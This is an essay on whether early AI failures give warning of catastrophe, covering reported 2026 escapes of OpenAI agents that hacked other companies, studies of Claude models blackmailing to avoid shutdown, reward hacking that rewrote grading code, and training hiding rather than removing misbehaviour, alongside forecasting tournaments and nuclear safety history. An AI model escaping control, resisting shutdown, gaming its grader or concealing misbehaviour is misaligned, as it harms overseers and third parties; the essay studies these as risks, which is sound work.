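The escapes of OpenAI's agents in 2026 were a partial test of this view. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents began breaking loose inside the company in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed this at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that it was much worse than the first announcements had implied. A company can therefore notice a danger months before potential regulators do. *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* (Csernatoni, 2026) adds that AI companies keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which others examine them.

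In October, three US government agencies listed ten practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. The agencies did respond, but all ten practices are voluntary.

### When a fix hides the problem

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, imagines a world in which companies respond to every problem they find and still lose control. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, early customer-service systems give false information and insult people. Companies train them to stop, complaints become rarer, and some observers conclude that the market has taken care of safety. Later systems fake research data to get good feedback, or steal money when asked to find profitable trades. Companies train them not to do that either, and known incidents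 become rarer again.

In the story, this training has mostly taught the systems not to get caught. An employee who wants to continue points to a chart on which more powerful systems have fewer incidents, and predicts that a big enough system will have none. But the chart would look the same if the systems had only become better at hiding. Suppose AI systems misbehave 1,000 times a month and people catch 10% of cases, so the chart shows 100 incidents, and after more training it shows 10. Misbehaviour may have fallen to 100 cases a month, or it may have stayed at 1,000 while the share people catch fell to 1%. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean during a crackdown on doping because he hid his drug use so well.

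Fixing early problems in this way could make people less willing to believe later warnings. Karnofsky says the details of his story are very unlikely to come true, and that his case for worrying about AI systems with dangerous goals is far from conclusive.

Researchers at Anthropic have seen part of this pattern in real systems. In 2025 the company reported tests in which its Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations. Misbehaviour in the tests fell from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the examples included better ethical reasoning. However, they found that training on near-copies of a test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate checks, and they warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect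 without removing much of it.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a similar result from 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Standard safety training made a model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it carried out tasks as an agent. Neither result shows that a model was hiding anything, since a model can also behave badly in a new situation just because its training didn't cover it.

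### Why people may leave a known danger alone

People may agree that a danger exists and still not deal with it. In Karnofsky's story, one employee of an AI company wants to slow down, and a colleague replies that a less cautious company would then take the lead. The strength of this reply depends on how the catastrophe would happen. Suppose each of two companies has a 5% chance of causing one if it hurries and a 1% chance if it is careful. The total risk is 9.8% if both hurry, 6% if one is careful and 2% if both are, so each company lowers the total risk by being careful, whatever the other does. But if the catastrophe would come from whichever company first builds a powerful enough system, slowing down may only change which company causes it.

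Some people who work on AI worry about competition. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Philbrick (2026) reported in a Slate newsletter.

Safety measures can also cost one group money while mostly benefiting others. Suppose a safeguard would cost a company $2 billion and lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit to the world is $10 billion. If the company is worth $500 billion and the disaster would destroy it, the company's own expected benefit is only $0.5 billion, so it would lose money by adopting the safeguard. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to be liable for what their agents do. Liability would give companies a reason to prevent damage they can afford to pay for, such as an agent hacking another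 firm. It would add little incentive in this example, because the company already stands to lose everything.

People may also disagree about what the evidence shows. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that experts will never agree on what any one observation means, partly because developers have a reason to play down worrying results. The 2026 incidents did divide experts. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, AI safety researchers mostly blamed a failure to give the agents the right goals, while cybersecurity specialists mostly blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions. A company that accepts one diagnosis may spend little on fixing the problem identified by the other. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objected to the word "rogue" on the grounds that it treats software as a person and obscures the important issues.

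Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If they are right, OpenAI hadn't put those methods in place, so finding the danger earlier would have helped only if it had changed the company's priorities.

Finally, people may have too little time to act on a warning. In Karnofsky's story, by the time people have diagnosed one incident, developers have already greatly improved the AI behind it. If a company needs nine months to understand and fix a fault but releases a new model every three months, the fix will be designed for a model three versions old.

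### Closing one route to catastrophe

A fix that works against one pathway to catastrophe may reduce the total risk by much less. If there are three independent pathways, for example, and new safeguards remove 90% of the risk from biological weapons, the best known of the three, the risk from the other two is unchanged.

| | Biological weapons | Attacks on power and water | Loss of control | Total risk |
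|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguards | 6% | 3% | 2% | 10.6% |
| With the safeguards | 0.6% | 3% | 2% | 5.5% |
| With the safeguards, if some attackers switch | 0.6% | 5% | 2% | 7.5% |

The total falls by only 48%, because the safeguards don't cover the other two pathways. If some of the attackers switch to power and water systems, which is called displacement, the total falls by only 30%.

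Preventing one danger can displace the risk elsewhere only if someone is looking for another way to reach a goal. Repairing one bridge doesn't make another more likely to collapse, but a burglar who finds the front door locked may try a window. An AI system seeking power might also look for another route if people blocked the obvious one.

Karnofsky points out that preventing AI systems from having dangerous goals would still leave other catastrophes possible. An authoritarian government could steal an advanced system and use it to stay in power indefinitely, or AI could help so many people design weapons that nobody could defend against them all.

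Kapoor and Narayanan reject the assumption that rogue agents would create an endless list of risks. They recommend identifying specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and building defences against each. This approach works well if a few pathways account for most of the danger, as in the table. If the danger is spread evenly over a hundred pathways, closing the three best known would remove only about 3% of it. But some measures, such as monitoring what agents do, could reduce the risk from several pathways at once.

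### Forecasts that reduce effort

A reassuring forecast can increase a risk even when people take the danger seriously, because each may leave the work to others. Suppose ten research groups are working separately on a safety problem, and each has a 30% chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If a forecaster announces this figure and eight groups stop working because they think their help isn't needed, the chance falls to 51%.

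A warning can have the same effect. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that readers will think things may turn out fine without their help, now that somebody has raised the alarm.

Extreme pessimism may also discourage people, because those who think nothing can help have little reason to try. In a passage quoted in *What are the best examples of self-fulfilling prophecies*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling.

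### Whether writing about dangerous AI makes AI dangerous

Developers first train a language model to predict a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. Shah mentioned that a model might learn to imitate a malicious AI from texts about AI safety, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. *Consider keeping your threat models private* argues that publishing descriptions of how AI could go wrong may therefore make those outcomes more likely.

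That post drew attention to an Anthropic experiment from January 2025. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues generated some documents claiming that Claude often cheats to score well on tasks, and others claiming that it never does. The documents discussed cheating but contained no examples of it. The largest model's rate of reward hacking was 4.7% before training on the documents, 9.1% after training on those about a cheating Claude, and 3.5% after training on those about an honest one. The rates for a smaller model, Haiku, were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. Realistic post-training almost entirely removed the worst effects, such as rewriting the code that graded the model's answers, but small increases in milder cheating sometimes remained.

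In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch that differed only in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. The researchers then tested the models on thousands of imaginary situations, each with a well-behaved option and a misaligned one. Some questions covered the same situations as the documents added to the training text, while others came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

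| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents about misbehaving AI had a small effect, and only on questions that matched the documents. After post-training, the model trained on these documents even made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. Removing text about AI had a larger effect, but the filter removed about 9% of all the training text, including neutral writing about AI, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing warnings.

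The benefit of the documents about well-behaved AI lasted better. After post-training, and when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. According to an earlier post about the experiment, further training on harmless material moved models back towards their habits from before post-training.

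OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of the same documents on a larger model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through mathematics and coding problems, with no safety training. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies differed in the expected direction, but by less than in the earlier study. In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on documents about AI behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents, they did not differ significantly on average.

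There is some evidence from commercial models. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a version of Claude 4 that, during training, sometimes imitated a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published research. Anthropic had to take extra steps to stop it. Euronews (2026) reported that the company also blames Claude's blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil. In support of this, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a different name. They also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training a model on stories about well-behaved AI and documents about Claude's intended values. But this doesn't prove that bad stories caused the blackmail, because the training could have reduced it even if it had another cause.

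The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, doesn't think the risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy is a reason to stop writing about the danger. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, it argues that post-training has much more influence than pretraining and that one more story is "a drop in the ocean". If the problem proves serious, companies can filter their training data. OpenAI's results support the claim about post-training. The Claude 4 case suggests that detailed transcripts of a named model misbehaving are an exception, because a later version may imitate them. A general warning probably informs people far more than it corrupts models.

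### Fixes that address causes

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies unfavourably with NASA. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers identified a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe as the probable cause and worked out how the cabin's pure oxygen had made the fire worse. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI system misbehaves, by contrast, its developers retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

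Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail and concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and not of tasks in which the model could use tools. They then trained a model to give thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. This worked as well on the blackmail tests as training on a dataset 28 times larger that closely imitated them, and it also produced better behaviour on a broader assessment. This work is closer to NASA's approach than Yudkowsky and Soares allow. But the researchers don't fully understand why their best methods work, and say they can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action.

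### What the two sides expect next

Kapoor and Narayanan, like Shah, expect AI to improve gradually enough for people to learn from smaller failures. They think the 2026 incidents support this, because the agents were bad at hiding their traces, the public found out while the agents were still far from causing serious harm, and the reaction was fierce. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this and still expect a more capable system to leave no traces.

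The two views imply different things about the next few years.

| | If people can learn from smaller failures | If early warning gives little protection |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour on tests that developers have trained for | Falls | Falls |
| Misbehaviour in unfamiliar situations | Also falls | Stays the same or rises |
| How people discover incidents | Quickly, while the harm is small | Later, as agents get better at hiding |
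| How companies and governments respond | They adopt lasting controls | They lose interest or draw the wrong lesson |

Better scores on familiar tests therefore can't settle the argument, although they are the easiest evidence for companies to produce. Surprise tests and independent investigations would be more informative, especially if they measured how long misbehaviour had gone unnoticed. Even good results wouldn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because their central claim is about systems powerful enough to defeat humanity, and nobody can safely test such systems.

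## Whether forecasting records show whose numbers to trust

Nobody will be able to tell for years which side is right about early warnings, so people who need a probability now may want to know whose forecasts have been more accurate so far. The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and the rest in biological, nuclear, climate or general long-term risks.

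### Four months of argument

Participants first made forecasts privately. They then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, joined mixed teams, and finally looked at other teams' forecasts. They could revise their forecasts at every stage.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, who helped lead the project, explained its incentives. The institute set aside money to reward accurate short-term forecasts in 2024 and 2030. For the long-term questions, participants also predicted what other groups would say, a form of reciprocal scoring, because a bonus payable in 2100 would motivate nobody. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash.

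According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained alive, and "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of the world's population died within five years. The final median estimates for AI were as follows.

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
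| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 12% | 6 |

The two groups' median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of 8. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a factor of 100 because they compared high estimates from one group with low estimates from the other. Individual answers varied far more than the medians. Even among superforecasters who gave a number above zero, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest.

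Before any discussion, the medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.5% and 6%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, almost entirely because the experts became less worried. Karger thought news at the time might have caused some of this change, and said persuasion was "largely a wash".

Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so the experts weren't more alarmed about everything. The groups disagreed most about dangers with no past cases to count.

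*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect the outcome to embarrass them. As evidence, it notes that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. That pattern could also reflect their beliefs about timing, since someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in 2060 should give ordinary forecasts for 2025. But timing doesn't as easily explain why the same participants overestimated how worried other people were.

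The format may also have discouraged people from changing their minds. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, wrote that the discussion was spread too thinly across 59 questions and that none of the experts he dealt with seemed to know much about machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

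Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. Karger said that the most worried experts may have been too busy to take part, while three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks weren't real. Both absences would have made the groups' views look more alike than they are.

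### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

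| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
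| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

These four events all depended heavily on how fast language models would improve, so someone who underestimated that would have been wrong on all four. If we count them as a single surprise, the results favour the experts by about 2 or 4 to 1. If the events were unrelated, we could multiply the ratios in the last column, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

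Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in green technology, but their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts' better results on AI may therefore reflect a habit of expecting fast progress as well as knowledge of AI.

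Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend formula either. Neither formula can replace judgement about human extinction from AI, since assuming no change always gives a probability of zero and there is no trend to continue.

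The institute also checked whether participants with better short-term forecasts gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An official therefore couldn't decide between a high estimate and a low one by finding the most accurate short-term forecasters.

A weak relationship between skill and risk estimates could still have gone undetected, because scores on 38 questions depend partly on luck. Suppose the true correlation is 0.2, and luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in scores. The measured correlation would then be about 0.1, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 169 people. Among members of the public who answered similar questions, the more accurate forecasters did give lower estimates of long-term risk, but that may only be because people who are careless with probabilities give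 high numbers to everything unlikely.

### Progress and danger

Forecasters can underestimate what AI will be able to do without underestimating how dangerous it will be. After the tournament, the institute asked superforecasters for the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, assuming somebody builds artificial general intelligence by 2070. Astral Codex Ten reports that their median rose from 0.38% to 1%. So even if they had been certain that such AI was coming, their estimate would have been a third of the experts' 3%. The rest of the disagreement is about what happens once the AI exists, and none of the first 38 questions tested that.

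The olympiad result still has some bearing on the risk. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems, and a forecaster who has been surprised by AI progress several times has reason to be less sure about its dangers too. But a superforecaster could accept both points, double or triple the 0.38%, and still have a much lower estimate than many of the experts.

The experts' success at forecasting benchmark scores also doesn't show that they are right about extinction. A car enthusiast may predict next year's top speeds better than an insurer and still be worse at predicting road deaths. To compare forecasts of danger directly, we would need results on questions such as how often AI systems cause serious harm and how quickly people respond. Even then, skill at forecasting very rare events would be hard to measure.

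More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One, also about capability, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed even more sharply, to find out why. Eleven were sceptics, made up of nine superforecasters and two experts. The other 11, the concerned group, were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant.

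The sceptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, although many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their minds. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement.

The institute had hoped that the groups disagreed about something they could check by 2030. Participants proposed questions that could be answered by then and said how each answer would change their estimates. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown without human help. The participants' estimates implied that settling it would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

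Karger explained to Rodriguez and Harris why the effect is so small. The sceptics would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if testers found these abilities, but they thought there was only about a 1% chance of that finding. The escapes of OpenAI's agents in 2026 resemble part of what the question describes, but they aren't enough to answer it. Even if the answer were clearly yes, the sceptics' estimate would be a twentieth of the concerned group's.

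The groups agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. For the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI, and the concerned group gave 40%. These numbers are close partly because the period is longer and partly because the outcomes included large falls in population and very low wellbeing as well as extinction. In the tournament medians, the gap between the groups also shrinks as the date gets later. The typical sceptic expected AI to replace humans in 2450 as the main force shaping the future, while the typical concerned participant expected this in 2045.

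Besides timing, the participants disagreed about three things:

- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Because of the last of these, the groups could agree completely on a warning about what would happen if nobody acted and still make different forecasts.

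The two groups also started from different reference classes. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust arguments with several steps. A record of short-term forecasts can't show which starting point is better for a situation that has never occurred.

### How the question changes the answer

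A survey can reach far more people than a tournament, but it gives them less time to think. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, which included four differently worded questions about extinction or similarly bad outcomes. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the median answer was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the other. Medians were similar across wordings, but individual answers varied widely. According to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 1,321 researchers answered the most general version, with a mean of 16.2% and the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%.

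Kauk asked 241 language models the same question, and their median answer was 10%. Many of their explanations cited surveys or experts, so their answers probably repeat what people have written and shouldn't count as 241 extra opinions.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes another survey, in which the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. This may be because learning the arguments convinces people, or because worried people are more likely to study them. The small effect of eight weeks of debate in 2023 favours the second explanation, at least for people who already have firm views.

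Changing the scale on which people answer can affect their estimates far more than rewording the event. For example, the college graduates' median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the scale changed. Before answering, they saw ten examples of events, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The institute later removed the smallest examples, and several people then chose the smallest number that remained. Those people may have meant only that extinction is very unlikely, without having a particular probability in mind.

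Examples can also correct an estimate that is too low. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger mentioned that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. One success doesn't show that examples help on average, and researchers can check an estimate for stings in a way they can't for AI extinction.

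Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, so they would probably change their answers less than the graduates did, but nobody had tested this when Karger spoke in 2024. Even a smaller shift could matter a great deal. If asking for odds lowered both groups' estimates a hundredfold, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become 0.004% and the experts' 3% would become 0.03%.

Karger recommends checking whether a decision would be the same with either group's number. The $10 billion rule discussed earlier was worth adopting if the chance of the disaster was above 0.2%. If that disaster were extinction by 2100, the rule would be worth adopting with either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3%, so an official wouldn't have to decide whom to trust. But it wouldn't be worth adopting with either figure divided by 100, unless the official valued human survival at far more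 than $10 trillion. How the institute asked the question could therefore affect this decision more than which group it asked.

### The 2026 panel

The institute now repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public in a three-year project called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Wording caused a problem here too, because *Introducing LEAP* presented a headline result as the probabilities of events when people had predicted how the panel would later judge those events. The institute revised the result.

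The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* shows that the two groups gave nearly the same forecasts of AI progress in spring 2026. Both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact about twice as much as experts had. The superforecasters seem to have learned from their earlier mistakes about AI progress, so those mistakes are a weaker reason to distrust their current forecasts.

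The next survey, on harm, ran from May 19 to June 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median probabilities for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

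In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The forecasts are therefore conditional on the speed of progress, not on what people do about the danger. In their written reasons, forecasters agreed that faster progress would leave less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity, and Shah disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the same question.

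Both figures for 2100 are below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 for a catastrophe of the same size, even though AI has since improved faster than most of them expected. The panel has different members, so we can't conclude that experts have become less worried.

Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% from experts and 35% from the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Superforecasters and experts both gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. That implies an overall chance of about one in six by then, so this forecast, unlike those about extinction, may be tested soon.

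## Whether experts can list the ways a disaster could happen

Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe from scenarios requires a list of them. If the list leaves out a likely scenario, the total will be too low, even if every probability on the list is correct. Carlsmith's six-step chain, for example, covers only one pathway. Nuclear engineers had the same problem in the 1970s, when they tried to estimate the chance of a meltdown in a type of commercial reactor that had never had one.

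### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers use two kinds of diagram to list the ways a system can fail. An event tree starts with something going wrong and works forwards, branching wherever a safeguard could succeed or fail. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its possible causes.

Suppose a clinic keeps vaccines in a freezer and has a 20% chance each year of a long power cut. The event tree for a power cut has three outcomes.

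| What happens after the power cut | Probability | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| The generator starts | 95% | Survive |
| The generator fails, but staff move the vaccines in time | 5% × 80% = 4% | Survive |
| The generator fails and nobody moves the vaccines | 5% × 20% = 1% | Spoil |

The chance of losing the vaccines in a given year is therefore 20% × 1% = 0.2%, or 1 in 500.

The 5% comes from a fault tree. The generator fails if its starter battery is flat (3%) or its fuel tank is empty (2%). Engineers call this an OR gate, because either cause is enough, and the combined chance is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 5%. If the clinic adds a spare battery, the generator loses its starting power only if both batteries are flat. This is an AND gate, and the chance of both being flat is 3% × 3% = 0.09%.

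Multiplying the two figures is correct only if the batteries fail independently. If a cold night can flatten both (a common-cause failure), the spare may add very little protection. The tree may also omit a cause. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody leaves the freezer door open overnight, the total risk is about 1.2%, six times the estimate, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the omission.

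### The Reactor Safety Study

According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) was the first large-scale use of these trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex system. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study's team of about 60 people for three years.

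Earlier estimates had relied on expert opinion. A 1957 government study found that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, officials polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). They admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

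Rasmussen's team drew event trees for thousands of possible accidents. Most began either with a break that let cooling water escape, called a loss-of-coolant accident, or with a "transient", such as a power failure, that forced the reactor to shut down. The team then used fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail, based on records of operator mistakes and of faulty pumps, pipes and valves. They could do this even for a type of system that had never failed as a whole.

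The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 per year for 100 reactors. It said its accident probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction, which gives a range for a meltdown of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year.

The worst accident they calculated would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards, with a probability of about one in a billion a year for each reactor. The 1957 experts had judged an accident with a similar death toll to be about a thousand times as likely. Operating records can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because even the higher one implies only one such accident in about a million reactor-years.

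The team conceded that there was no way to prove their list of accidents complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one. Their best reason was that a large amount of radioactivity can escape only if the fuel melts. Engineers understood what could melt it, so they could work backwards from that single event to its possible causes.

### What the reviewers found

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the commission appointed outside reviewers led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but found the error bounds "greatly understated". They couldn't tell whether the meltdown estimate was too high or too low. They blamed missing data, poor statistics and an inadequate treatment of common-cause failures. In the trees, parts were also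 counted as either working or failed, even those that can partly fail, such as a valve that leaks.

Lewis and colleagues considered a complete tree impossible in principle. Analysts can only try to show that whatever they leave out adds little risk, and the reviewers weren't convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little as the study claimed. In 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The fire disabled several cooling systems at once, but the operators improvised another way to cool the reactor. Trees can therefore understate both how often safeguards fail together and how well people respond.

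People on both sides accepted that the study's uncertainty range was too narrow. Lewis said in a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he thought Rasmussen agreed. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defended the study against the charge of optimism and argued that its average result was most likely 12 times too high, but also found its error bars too small by a factor of 13. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now acknowledges in its own history of the study that the executive summary presented the low probabilities more confidently than the calculations justified.

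### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, six months after the review, part of the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators had stopped, pressure in the reactor had risen, and a relief valve had opened and then stuck open. The President's Commission later classed the leak through the valve as a small loss-of-coolant accident. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators didn't realise that water was escaping. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

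Rasmussen's team had already identified this kind of accident as important. According to Lewis and colleagues, the 1975 study had concluded that transients, small losses of coolant and human error all contributed substantially to the risk. The accident at Three Mile Island involved all three. In September 1978 the reviewers had complained that neither the commission's research nor its regulation gave these dangers enough priority. Someone who read only the executive summary might have missed them, since it mentions breaks "of various sizes" without singling out small ones.

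The same sequence had begun at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and its core survived. Engineers at the company that had supplied both reactors urged it to give operators clearer instructions, but Three Mile Island had received none by the time of its accident. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), in which the US Congress's auditors reviewed eight investigations, reports that the commission had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had considered most of them unimportant.

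The study did lead to some repairs. In one of the two reactor types, the largest contributor to meltdown risk it found was a problem with a check valve, which allows water to flow in only one direction. By the time of the 1978 review, the problem had been dealt with in every affected reactor. A faulty valve has an obvious repair, but preventing operators from misreading an accident required changes to their training, their instruments and the regulator's priorities.

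### What the accident record shows about the estimate

One meltdown doesn't refute an estimate of 1 in 20,000. By September 1978 the largest US reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years. The study's main estimate implies a 1.5% chance of a meltdown in that time, and the top of its range implies 7%. If the main estimate was 12 times too high, as Science Applications, Inc. thought likely for the study's average result, the chance was about 0.1%.

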